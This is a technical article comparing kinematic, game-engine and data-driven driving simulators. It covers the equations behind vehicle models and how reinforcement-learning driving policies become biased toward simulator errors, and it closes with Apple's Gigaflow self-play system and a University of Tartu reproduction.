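# The sim-to-real gap in driving simulators: kinematic, game-engine and data-driven approaches compared

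## What a driving simulator models, and the three ways of building one

A driving simulator is a computer program that models a road, the traffic on it and the car itself. Developers of automated vehicles use simulators to train and test driving policies, which are learned functions that turn what a vehicle observes into a driving action (such as a given amount of steering or acceleration) or a planned path for the next few seconds. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, and engineers can replay a rare situation as often as they like. Road testing alone would also take too long. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note that proving a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, and that a change to the software can require new evidence.

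Every part of a driving simulator only approximates the real thing. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the same situation in reality. A policy trained in a faulty simulator can learn a lasting error, called policy bias, and repeat it on real roads. The possible faults depend on what the simulator computes.

### The driving loop

A simulator advances in small time steps, often a tenth of a second long, and repeats the same sequence at each one. It assembles an observation for the car, and the policy turns that observation into an action. The simulator then moves the car accordingly, moves all the other road users, and checks whether anything has collided or left the road.

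*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator of the same name from the robotaxi company Waymo and Google DeepMind, and shows the whole simulation loop in four lines of code. One command loads a traffic scene. Then, until the episode ends, the policy picks an action based on the current observation and a "step" command computes the next state. The scenes come from nine-second recordings of real traffic. The simulator takes the first second as its starting point and simulates the remaining eight seconds in 80 steps.

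This is a closed loop because the policy's actions affect what it observes next. If the policy lets the car drift thirty centimetres to the left, the next observation comes from thirty centimetres further left, and the policy has to drive from there. In an open-loop test, the policy receives a fixed series of recorded observations, and engineers compare its outputs with what the human driver did. However bad an output is, the next frame still shows the road from where the human driver was, so small errors never build up into large ones.

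Some tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. The first version of NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives, takes a single plan from the policy and simulates it for a few seconds in a scene that does not react. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies this as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based scores. NAVSIM's second version adds a further round of artificial observations that depend on the first plan, which makes it closer to closed-loop but not fully so.

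A simulator can also be closed-loop for the policy's own car and open-loop for the other cars. In Waymax's simplest setting, the other cars replay their recorded movements, so they will drive into the policy's car if it stops somewhere the original car did not. Waymax can instead control the other cars with the intelligent driver model, a rule that sets a car's acceleration from its distance to the vehicle in front and how fast that gap is closing. These cars brake for an obstacle but cannot steer around it, because they stay on their recorded paths.

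Training and testing use the same loop for different purposes. During training, a learning algorithm keeps changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, it changes the policy to increase a numerical reward from the simulator. During a test, the policy stays fixed and engineers judge how well it performs. A simulator that is more forgiving than the real world then gives false confidence, as Lambertenghi and colleagues put it, while one with faults of its own raises false alarms and sends engineers looking for defects that the car does not have. UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules for automated driving require manufacturers to ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. Errors in a training simulator cause a different problem, because the policy adapts to them.

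### The parts that can be wrong

*How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users among the things that differ between a simulator and the world. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components (scenario, actors, perception, localization, actuation, and the computer with its driving software) and point out that each can be real or simulated independently. For example, a real car can brake for a virtual pedestrian. For a policy that learns in simulation, the list must also include the reward and the timing.

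Road layout is the most basic thing a driving simulator models, and even a map taken from real streets contains mistakes. GPUDrive, a simulator from New York University and Stanford, loads its roads from Waymo's published recordings. Some of those maps label the exit of a car park as an impassable road edge. As a result, roughly 2% of the cars cannot reach their destination (Kazemkhani, Pandva and colleagues, *GPUDrive*, 2024).

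A simulator can get other road users wrong in more ways, because it has to model their behavior as well as their presence. Cars replayed from recordings never yield to the simulated car, while rule-driven cars yield according to a formula. In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other cars and learn from one another. This traffic does react, but its behavior is also a product of the simulator.

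Simulated sensors vary in how faithful their signal is and, separately, in how much it reveals. GPUDrive can imitate a lidar, which measures distance with laser beams, by casting rays at the surrounding cars. But every simulated car is a box of fixed height, so the rays never pass over a bonnet, as they often would on a real street. In another mode, which its developers call "somewhat unphysical" and intend mainly for debugging, GPUDrive gives the policy information about every object within a set radius, even if something blocks the view. Such exact information, which no sensor on a car could supply, is called a privileged observation.

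Timing is easy to overlook. In the four-line loop above, the world stands still while the policy computes an action, but on a road the traffic keeps moving while the camera delivers its image, the computer processes it and the brakes build up pressure.

Unlike the other items on the list, the reward has no counterpart on the road. It is the developers' attempt to express good driving as a number. By default, GPUDrive gives a reward of 1 when a car reaches the last position in its recording and 0 otherwise, and Kazemkhani and colleagues used no penalty for collisions in their experiments. A car that reaches that position is removed from the scene. In one of their training set-ups, Fu and colleagues instead subtracted a point for each step a car spent in a collision or off the road, and gave no reward for progress. Under that rule, a car that stopped immediately and stayed still would get the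 top score, provided nobody drove into it.

### How the car moves: the kinematic bicycle model

Vehicle motion has the most settled mathematics of any part of a driving simulator. Many simulators use the kinematic bicycle model, which replaces the two wheels on each axle with a single wheel at the axle's centre. "Kinematic" means that the model describes motion without the forces that produce it. *The Hybrid Extended Bicycle* (2023) notes that the model also assumes that the body neither pitches nor rolls and that the tyres do not slip.

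Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, give the equations in this form:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta, \qquad \dot{v} = a$$

$$\beta = \arctan\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f+l_r}\tan\delta\right)$$

A dot over a symbol means its rate of change. The position of the car's centre of mass on the map is $(x, y)$, $\psi$ is the heading (the direction in which the car points) and $v$ is the speed. The distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles are $l_f$ and $l_r$. The angle between the heading and the centre of mass's direction of travel is $\beta$; the two directions differ slightly in a bend. The policy's action supplies the acceleration $a$ and the front wheel's steering angle $\delta$. The simulator then multiplies each rate by the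 length of the time step, $\Delta t$, and adds the result to the old value, so the new $x$ is $x + \dot{x}\,\Delta t$.

The test car of Kong and colleagues, a Hyundai Azera, had $l_f = 1.105$ m and $l_r = 1.738$ m. If it travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) with the front wheels turned by 5 degrees, the equations give a $\beta$ of about 3 degrees and a heading that changes by 17.6 degrees a second, which takes the car round a circle of 32.5 m radius. At twice the speed, the model sends the car round the same circle, although the sideways acceleration rises from 3.1 to 12.3 m/s², about one and a quarter times gravity. Ordinary tyres cannot hold a car in such a turn. A real Azera would slide wide, but the model cannot reproduce this because its equations leave out tyre slip.

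So the bicycle model should be used only up to a limit, which *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) sets at a sideways acceleration of $0.5\mu g$. Here $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $\mu$ is the road's friction coefficient, which is close to 1 on dry asphalt and far lower on ice. The limit comes from comparing the steering angles that the bicycle model and a much fuller vehicle model need for the same curve. The bicycle model's angle is the same at every speed, while the fuller model's angle changes once the tyres begin to slip. For the 32.5 m circle and a $\mu$ of 1, the limit is about 45 km/h.

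Not every simulator enforces such a limit. Waymax can flag motion as infeasible if the acceleration along the road exceeds 6 m/s² or the curvature exceeds 0.3 per metre, but it checks the two separately, so the impossible turn above would pass.

Each simulator also adds its own simplifications. GPUDrive puts the centre of mass halfway between the axles and uses the car's full length as the distance between them. For a given steering angle, the turning radius is proportional to that distance. A car is considerably longer than the distance between its axles, so every simulated car turns much more widely than it should. In Waymax's version, the action sets the curvature directly and vehicle length has no effect, so a lorry and a small hatchback turn alike. Kong and colleagues found that longer time steps also make the computed turn wider. Real cars tend to run wide in bends too, so this error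 partly cancelled the model's own, and the coarser calculation came closer to the truth than the finer one.

A dynamic model starts from forces. In the dynamic version of the bicycle, the car has a mass $m$ and a yaw inertia $I_z$ (its resistance to being turned), and the tyres push it sideways with forces $F_f$ at each front wheel and $F_r$ at each rear wheel:

$$\dot{v}_y = -\dot{\psi}\,v_x + \frac{2}{m}\left(F_f\cos\delta + F_r\right), \qquad \ddot{\psi} = \frac{2}{I_z}\left(l_f F_f - l_r F_r\right)$$

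Here $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the car's speeds along its own forward and sideways axes. Each force depends on the tyre's slip angle, which is the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels. In the simplest tyre model, force is proportional to slip angle. This holds only in gentle driving, and the sources collected in *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) give different limits. One restricts this dynamic model to sideways accelerations below 0.4 $g$, and another to below 0.2 $g$.

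Fuller models also account for the way a car's weight shifts to the outer wheels in a bend and to the front wheels under braking, which changes the grip of each tyre. The reference model of Polack and colleagues has nine degrees of freedom: three for the car's movement along the ground, two for pitch and roll, and one for the spin of each wheel. It leaves out the inner workings of the engine and brakes. Actuator delay, the lag between a command and the response of the pedal or steering rack, needs a separate term. Tyre models break down as a car comes to a halt because the slip-angle formula divides by the car's speed. The kinematic model is cruder but doesn't have this problem, so it may well be more usable in stop-and-go city traffic.

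### Three families

A kinematic simulator moves road users as boxes using geometric equations like the ones above, without modelling forces or producing realistic sensor images. At every step it computes a new position, heading and speed for each box and tests whether any boxes overlap. The observation is a list of numbers, such as the road points within 50 metres and the relative positions of other cars. *From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation* (Mütsch, Gremmelmaier and colleagues, 2023) calls this type "abstract dynamics simulation" and recommends it for prediction, planning and control, since it lacks the sensor images a perception system needs.

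Because the simulator doesn't render images, each step takes little computation, and hundreds of scenes can run in parallel on one graphics processor. Speed is usually measured in agent steps per second, where an agent step is one simulated time step of one road user. These figures must be compared with some care because they may include parked cars, so Kazemkhani and colleagues report a separate figure for road users that have to travel to a destination.

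A game-engine simulator renders a hand-made three-dimensional world and computes vehicle physics with video-game software. The best-known example is CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. At every step, the program calculates how the vehicles move under the forces on them, places every model in the scene, and produces an image for each camera on the car, either by projecting the surfaces of objects onto a grid of pixels (rasterisation) or by following rays of light (ray tracing). Because the program placed every object, it can also supply exact labels for each image. However, people have to build the streets, cars and pedestrians beforehand. *OASim* (Yan, Pi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the expense of such simulators to this manual work, and part of their sim-to-real gap to limited photorealism and too little variety in the traffic.

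A data-driven simulator generates its sensor data from real recordings. It can redraw a recorded image as it would have looked from slightly further left, or rebuild the recorded street as a three-dimensional scene and render it from any nearby viewpoint. It can also use a neural network trained on many hours of driving video to generate the next frame directly, given the car's action. Names for these methods vary. *WorldOcc* (2026), for instance, distinguishes "reconstruction simulators" from "generative simulators" without grouping them under one heading.

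The families describe how a simulator produces its main output, and Mütsch and colleagues concede that the boundaries between them can blur. VISTA, a data-driven simulator from MIT, redraws recorded images, but the four-step procedure in *VISTA 2.0* (2021) begins by moving the car with a kinematic model. The program then looks up the recorded frame nearest to the car's new position, projects it into three dimensions and redraws it from the car's point of view. Because the images come from a real camera while the motion is calculated with simple geometry, a policy can receive realistic images in the same step as the car handles unrealistically. OASim, which rebuilds streets from recordings, still relies on people to mark lanes and traffic signs by hand for its map, and on a traffic simulator to move the other cars.

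The label "data-driven" is ambiguous. Fu and colleagues and Kazemkhani and colleagues apply it to their simulators, Waymax and GPUDrive, with some reason, since both take their maps, starting positions and replayed traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of over 100,000 short recordings of real traffic. But both are kinematic simulators, because they move boxes by geometric equations and produce no realistic sensor data. The recordings reach them as tracks of boxes on a map. Waymax's developers state that they do not intend to support sensor simulation, and the closest thing to a sensor in GPUDrive is the ray scan of fixed-height boxes. GPUDrive runs on software named the Madrona Game Engine, but it does not belong to the second family, because Madrona supplies no hand-made city or camera images. Madrona runs many small worlds in parallel and provides collision checks and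 the ray scan.

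## How a policy becomes biased towards its simulator

Reinforcement learning scores a policy by its return, which is the total reward it collects over a drive. Two drives with the same policy rarely go the same way, so comparisons use the expected (average) return:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathcal{M}$ is the environment it drives in, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sim-to-real gap of a policy is its expected return in the simulator minus its expected return on the road:

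$$G(\pi)=J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap this way but allows any measure of performance in place of the return. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute value, which loses the sign. The sign matters for safety. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), a policy has to keep its expected harm below a limit, and the gap reduces the safety margin only when the simulator is optimistic, meaning that the policy does less harm in simulation than in reality.

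Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, use the same name for a different quantity, the difference between the policy's performance in the real environment and that of the best possible policy there. If a policy scores 70 in the simulator and 60 on the road, and the best possible policy would score 90 on the road, the gap is 10 by the formula above and 30 by theirs.

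$J_{\text{real}}$ can be hard to measure. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulated rewards may rely on exact data, such as every collision, that nobody can collect in the real world. Engineers may then have to compare a cruder measure, such as the number of times a safety driver took over.

### How small errors add up over a drive

A simulator's error in a single step of a tenth of a second may be tiny. The simulation lemma describes what such errors can do to a whole drive. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved it for an algorithm that builds its own model of an unknown environment. Their environment has $N$ possible states. In each one the policy chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a next state with fixed probabilities. If every probability and every average reward in the model is within $\alpha$ of its true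 value, the return of a policy over $T$ steps is correct to within $\varepsilon$, provided that

$$\alpha = O\left(\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,J_{\max}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

where $J_{\max}$ is the largest return possible in $T$ steps. The $O$ stands for a constant that Kearns and Singh leave unspecified, but the square already makes the condition demanding. To halve the error in the return, the model's probabilities must be four times as accurate. If the return is an average per step, a drive ten times as long needs a hundred times the accuracy.

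Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual modern version with its constants, for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\left|V-\hat V\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$V$ and $\hat V$ are the policy's expected returns in reality and in the simulator from the same starting state. $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward, and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states. $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the return, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to that number, while the effect of next-state errors grows with its square, because a car that ends up in the wrong place can keep receiving the wrong rewards for the rest of the drive.

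This version is very loose over long drives. It lets fresh probability go astray at every step, until more than 100% of it is in the wrong place. Lobel and Parr kept track of how much was still correct and derived a bound that nobody can improve on. For a drive of $H$ steps with no discounting and correct rewards, it is

$$\left|V-\hat V\right| \le H-\frac{2}{\epsilon_T}\left(1-\left(1-\frac{\epsilon_T}{2}\right)^{H}\right)$$

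To apply their worst case to driving, suppose a policy earns 1 point per step until it crashes and nothing afterwards. It never crashes in the simulator, but on the road each step carries a 0.5% chance of a crash, which makes $\epsilon_T$ 0.01. Over the 80 steps of a Waymax scene, the policy scores 80 in simulation and about 66 on the road, where a third of the drives end in a crash. Over 800 steps, it loses about 604 of its 800 points. The older bound allows an error of 15.8 points for the short drive and 1,598 for the long one, which is twice the most the policy could lose on the long drive.

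The lemma is more useful for explaining how errors compound than for certifying a particular simulator, because it compares the probabilities of exact states. A kinematic simulator moves the car to one exact point. If the real car ends up a centimetre away, the two distributions do not overlap, so $\epsilon_T$ has its maximum value of 2 and the bound is useless, although a centimetre rarely matters to a driver. Kearns and Singh also assume that the policy observes the full state of the environment, so their result does not cover faulty sensors.

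It also requires accuracy everywhere, including in states that the policy never reaches. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead weights each error by how often the policy visits that state in the simulator. A fault in a part of the map the policy never visits then has no weight, but training changes where the policy goes.

### Why optimisation makes matters worse

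Training searches for a policy that scores highly in the simulator. A policy can score highly by driving well or by reaching situations where the simulator's errors raise its score. The learning algorithm receives only the score, so it cannot distinguish between them. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) mentions indoor robots whose policies took shortcuts in simulation through space that a real robot could not cross.

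Lobel and Parr show that the policy selected in a simulator can perform worse on the road than the best policy by up to twice the error in the simulation lemma. The simulator may underestimate the value of the policy that is best on the road by the full error and overestimate another policy's value by just as much. If the other policy then scores higher in the simulator, training selects it.

Simulator faults can cause overrating even if they favour no policy in particular. Suppose that several policies drive equally well and would all score 80 on the road. Each policy's simulator score is 80 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 points. For a policy picked in advance, the simulator is right on average. However, an engineer who tries 10 policies and keeps the highest scorer gets one that is overrated by about $1.54\sigma$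 on average. With 1,000 policies, the average overrating is about $3.24\sigma$, so the winner scores about 86.5 in simulation but still 80 on the road.

Real policies differ in quality, so selecting the one with the highest score does some good. If their true scores also vary normally with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest-scoring of 1,000 policies is on average $2.29\sigma$ better than a typical policy and overrated by the same amount, so half of its apparent advantage is real.

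Reinforcement learning changes one policy in many small steps rather than choosing from a list. Successive policies share most of their errors, so nobody can say how many independent attempts a training run amounts to. The errors also may not be normally distributed. A single loophole in the simulator can raise a policy's simulated score by far more than three standard deviations, and once the policy starts to exploit it, each further update can increase that exploitation.

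Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overrating the simulation optimisation bias. They describe a simulator by its physical parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction and delays, whose real values are uncertain and follow some probability distribution. Training draws $n$ sets of parameters and looks for the policy settings $\theta$ with the highest average return over them, $\hat J_n(\theta)$. The bias is

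$$b=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\right]-\max_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]\;\ge\;0$$

The first term is the winning policy's training score, averaged over many possible draws. The second is the best return that any single policy can achieve over the whole distribution. The bias cannot be negative because, on every draw, the winning policy scores at least as high as the policy that is best over the whole distribution, and that policy's score averages out to its true return.

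In one illustration, a person in a catapult does not know whether they are on Mars or Venus and wants to fly as low as possible. They can adjust only how far the spring extends, and they choose the setting using simulated shots. With 30 simulated draws of the planet, the result was too optimistic by about 0.91 m on average. The bias shrinks as the number of draws increases.

The bias that Muratore and colleagues describe comes from having too few samples of a correct distribution. More sampling removes that bias, but not an error that every sample shares. If every simulated catapult ignored air resistance, the average over a million samples would still be wrong. The gap $G$ includes both errors.

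Muratore and colleagues also trained policies for two laboratory devices, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained only on the manufacturer's parameters solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, they succeeded in only two of the ball trials, with 40 trials per policy, and in none of the pole trials. Most of the policies trained on varied parameters worked on the hardware without further training.

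Their algorithm checks whether a policy has overfitted to the simulators drawn for training. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then retrains copies of it on fresh sets. If the copies do much better than the candidate on the fresh sets, the candidate depends too heavily on its original set, and the algorithm starts again with more simulators. The check takes a lot of computation because most of the simulated driving goes into retraining the copies, and it only tests how well the policy carries over to other simulators drawn from the same distribution.

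Adding detail to a simulator may not stop a policy from becoming biased towards it, because the policy can come to depend on details that are slightly wrong. Muratore and colleagues recount that early work on the reality gap recommended minimal simulators with added noise, which give the policy fewer small details to depend on. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* cites a more recent finding that lower-fidelity simulation can improve real-world robot navigation.

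### Other routes to bias

Some biases can arise even where the simulated physics is perfect, for example when the reward leaves out a rule. If a policy is rewarded for reaching its destination and the reward has no term for traffic lights, driving through a red light is the correct solution to the problem it was set. Policies trained by self-play have found a loophole of this kind at red lights. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the simulation lemma that reward errors are less severe than errors in the model of what happens next. This is true of small reward errors, but a missing rule is a large one, because the reward for driving through a red light is wrong by the whole value of the rule and the policy meets red lights frequently. A missing rule is often easy to add once somebody has noticed the behaviour.

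Privileged observations cause a less visible problem. For example, a simulated street might have a parked van, sometimes with a pedestrian behind it. If the simulator gives the policy the position of everyone nearby, the policy can pass the van at 50 km/h and brake in time whenever somebody is there. Slowing down when nobody is there only makes the trip longer, so training discourages it. On the road, the pedestrian enters the camera's view at the last moment, perhaps 10 m ahead. Even with instant braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 16 m to stop from 50 km/h, but only a little over 8 m from 36 km/h. A human driver slows down because the van blocks the view. A policy trained with privileged observations has not learned to do this, because in simulation it could assume that nobody was behind the van unless it was given their position. It drives the same way on the road, even though the camera cannot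 see behind the van. Training from simplified camera views, as in the projects Gigapixel and Pictura, avoids this by hiding from the policy whatever the van would hide from a real camera.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in training but not reliably afterwards. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which documents an openly released driving policy, describes two. The first is a set of target points that the policy can receive, 40, 60 and 80 m ahead on the intended route. Following these points is easier than interpreting the camera image, so a policy may steer towards one even when it lies off the road. The second is the car's own speed. In most recorded driving, speed changes little over the next few seconds, so a policy that maintains its current speed is right most of the time but brakes too late when the car in front slows down.

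KE:SAI addresses this by withholding both cues at first. The network learns to recognise its surroundings without them, then learns to drive with the speed but no target points, and receives the points only in the last stage. Even then, training drops each point with a probability of 91%, so about three quarters of the examples have none. This policy learned from about 1,800 hours of driving data, most of it recorded on real roads, so its shortcuts come mainly from the habits of ordinary traffic. A simulator can add its own shortcuts, because anything it generates in a regular way may be correlated with the right action. VISTA's simulated event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness, introduced one such shortcut.

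Simulated traffic can give way more readily than real drivers do. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that robot simulators typically model people as simplified agents with preset movements and basic reactions, and that a policy may exploit the mistaken assumptions behind them. In driving, the most obvious case is a lane change into a narrow gap. A car under the intelligent driver model starts to brake within a tenth of a second, after travelling 1.4 m at 50 km/h, whereas a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 21 m first. If the reward favours quick progress, a policy surrounded by such cars will learn that it can force its way in. In self-play, copies of one policy may settle on a convention, such as which car goes first where the road narrows, that works only because they all share it. Replayed recordings can instead make a policy too cautious, because the recorded cars never yield and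 the policy can learn to wait for gaps much larger than it needs.

Covariate shift is a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets in use. The policy often brings it about by its own small mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed it for policies that learn by copying an expert. Suppose that a policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability $\epsilon$, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. If no action can cost more than 1 per step, then over $T$ steps

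$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\epsilon$$

where $C$ is the expected total cost and $\pi^{*}$ is the expert. The square has a simple origin. The policy has $T$ opportunities to make a first mistake. After that mistake it may be somewhere the expert never was, where its training is no guide, and it may go on making mistakes for up to $T$ further steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula for an unfavourable case, in which a program predicts the next item in a sequence from its own last answer. With an error rate of 0.1% and 80 steps, the formula gives about 3.1 mistakes on average. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, there would be 0.08.

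A policy does much better if it practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to. DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, lets the policy drive, records where it ends up, asks the expert what to do there, and retrains on all the data collected so far. If the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, the extra cost then grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. A closed-loop simulator offers the same kind of practice without the danger, which is a strong reason to train in one.

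Training in a simulator only helps a policy handle the mistakes that happen in the simulator. If a real car responds to steering a little later than the simulated one, it will drift into positions that were rare in training. The policy may act poorly there, which moves the car into even less familiar positions, so an error that looks harmless in any single step can eventually take the car off the road.

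### What domain randomisation can correct

Domain randomisation draws new values at the start of each training episode for simulator properties that the developers are unsure of, such as the car's mass, the grip of the road, the steering delay or the colour of the light. A policy that exploits one value does badly on the others, so training favours behaviour that works across the range. Hu and colleagues describe the aim as having the simulated parameters cover the real ones.

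The policy can handle the variation in two ways. It can compromise, for instance by always braking early enough for a wet road, which wastes time on a dry one. It can also use memory of how the car has responded over the last few seconds to infer roughly which variant it is in, and adapt. Chen and colleagues stress the importance of memory in their theory. They model the simulator as a set of environments with different parameters, assume that one of them is the real world, and take the policy with the best average return over the set. If the variants are finite in number and clearly distinguishable, the policy's shortfall against the best real-world policy grows only with the cube of the logarithm of the drive's length. In their harder cases, it grows roughly with the square root of the length. In both cases, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as drives get longer.

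These guarantees assume that the policy can get from any state to any other within a limited average time. That is reasonable for a robot arm, which can always move back, but a car that has hit a wall can't return to its earlier state. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the drive. For example, a policy that has to brake hard once to find out how slippery the road is may not get a second attempt. Their results therefore explain why randomisation can work, but don't guarantee that a randomised policy will drive safely.

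A parameter range that is too narrow may exclude the real value, while one that is too wide makes the policy prepare for conditions that never occur. In experiments by Muratore and colleagues, one method lost some performance under normal conditions but did better under difficult ones. Trials on the real system can help set the range. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, train a policy on one distribution of parameters, measure its return on the real system, and use the result to choose the distribution for the next round.

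Varying a simulator's parameters cannot add an effect that is absent from every variant. The kinematic bicycle model has no tyre slip, so no choice of axle distances and steering angles will produce a skid. Rule-driven cars that stay on their recorded paths will not swerve under any setting of the rule. Nor does varying the parameters correct a reward that ignores red lights, or stop a policy from receiving the positions of hidden pedestrians. Somebody has to notice what is missing and add it. One way to do so, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe, is to train a second model on the differences between simulated and real motion and use it to correct the simulator's output. This can add effects that nobody has written equations for, but only those that occur in the real data.

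### Telling bias from random error and lack of skill

When a car drives badly after its policy was trained in simulation, the cause may be bias towards the simulator, chance, or a policy that was never any good.

Lack of skill is the easiest to identify, since the policy also fails in the simulator. The gap $G$ does not measure it, because a policy that gets stuck at every roundabout, simulated or real, may have a gap of zero. The definition used by Chen and colleagues captures the failure, because it compares the policy with the best one possible, but it does not separate lack of skill from bias. A small $G$ does not rule out bias either. If the simulated brakes are too good and the simulated traffic is too aggressive, the policy brakes too late and waits too long, but the two errors may cancel out in the total score.

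Random error averages out over many runs, but a bias remains because it keeps the same direction. Suppose a car takes the same bend 25 times and runs 20 cm inside the intended line on average, with a standard deviation of 30 cm. The standard error of that average is about 6 cm, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the offset, though a single run could not have shown this.

Even a consistent error may have a cause outside the simulator, such as a slightly crooked camera that shifts the car to one side every time. The most direct way to find out is to correct the suspected fault in the simulator, train again, and see whether the behaviour changes. GPUDrive's axle distance, which equals the car's full length, would be a good test case. For a car 4.8 m long whose axles are really 2.8 m apart, a policy in GPUDrive has to turn the front wheels by about 14 degrees to follow a bend of 20 m radius.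 On a real car of the same size, that angle gives a circle of less than 12 m radius. The policy would steer back after its next observation, but it would turn in too sharply at the next bend as well. If it no longer did this after retraining with the correct distance, the simulator was the cause.

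## Gigaflow and its reproduction in Tartu: self-play in kinematic simulators

Gigaflow is a kinematic simulator from Apple. Its developers used it to train a driving policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic without recordings of human driving, and the policy beat the best earlier methods on three public benchmarks. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) attribute the policy's performance to the scale of its training.

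Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, then tried to build a similar system for a car they want to run in Tartu. Their policies did far worse on the same benchmarks. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they inspected the failures one by one and traced many of them to particular features of the simulator and the reward.

### How Gigaflow works

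Gigaflow uses eight maps made for the game-engine simulator CARLA, with 136 km of drivable lanes in total. It rescales, skews and mirrors these maps to make 128 variants. It runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Each road user starts at a random position and gets a random destination, with up to three waypoints along the route. Traffic jams, merges and blocked junctions arise without scripting because many road users are trying to get to different places.

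A step lasts 0.3 seconds. At each one, the policy picks one of 12 actions, which combine a forward and a sideways jerk (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes). The simulator updates the car's accelerations accordingly and then works out the steering angle $\delta$ that the new sideways acceleration $a_{\text{lat}}$ requires:

$$\kappa=\frac{a_{\text{lat}}}{v^{2}},\qquad \delta=\arctan(L\kappa),\qquad |a_{\text{lat}}|\le 4\ \text{m/s}^2$$

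Here $\kappa$ is the curvature of the path (1 divided by its radius), $v$ is the speed and $L$ is the distance between the axles. The usual kinematic bicycle model starts from a steering angle instead and doesn't limit the sideways acceleration. Gigaflow limits it to 4 m/s², so the tightest curve a car can take has a radius of 25 m at 10 m/s and 100 m at 20 m/s. This limit is below $0.5\mu g$, or about 4.9 m/s² on dry asphalt, the highest acceleration at which Polack and colleagues trust the bicycle model. Gigaflow doesn't model tyre slip, but on a dry road its cars don't corner hard enough for that to matter much.

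The same neural network drives every road user, from pedestrians to lorries. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a length between 0.8 and 7 m, a width between 0.8 and 3 m, a top speed, and a factor for how strongly the vehicle responds to steering and throttle. It sets the distance between the axles to 60% of the length, which is much closer to a real car's ratio than GPUDrive's 100%. The network receives all these properties as inputs.

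The reward has nine terms, which cover reaching waypoints, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane keeping, forward progress, reversing, red lights and time. Most of the weights are random and differ between road users. For example, a collision at speed $v$ subtracts $\alpha+0.1v$ points, with $\alpha$ anywhere between 0 and 3, while reaching a waypoint adds 1 point. In a crash at 10 m/s, the most careful driver loses 4 points and the most reckless loses only 1, the same amount that one waypoint adds.

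Each road user receives its own reward weights but not those of the others, so it cannot tell whether an approaching car is careful or reckless. In self-play, copies of one policy may come to rely on each other's cooperation, and this uncertainty counters that. Gigaflow also makes up to 5% of road users temporarily blind to other vehicles and has up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The policy does not learn from the drives of these impaired road users, but it still has to learn to avoid them.

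Some parts of the simulator are deliberately unrealistic. Red lights last at most 10 seconds because training discounts later rewards, and the delay from a long red light could reduce their value by more than the penalty for driving through. The developers found that policies trained on short red lights also waited at the longer ones in the benchmarks.

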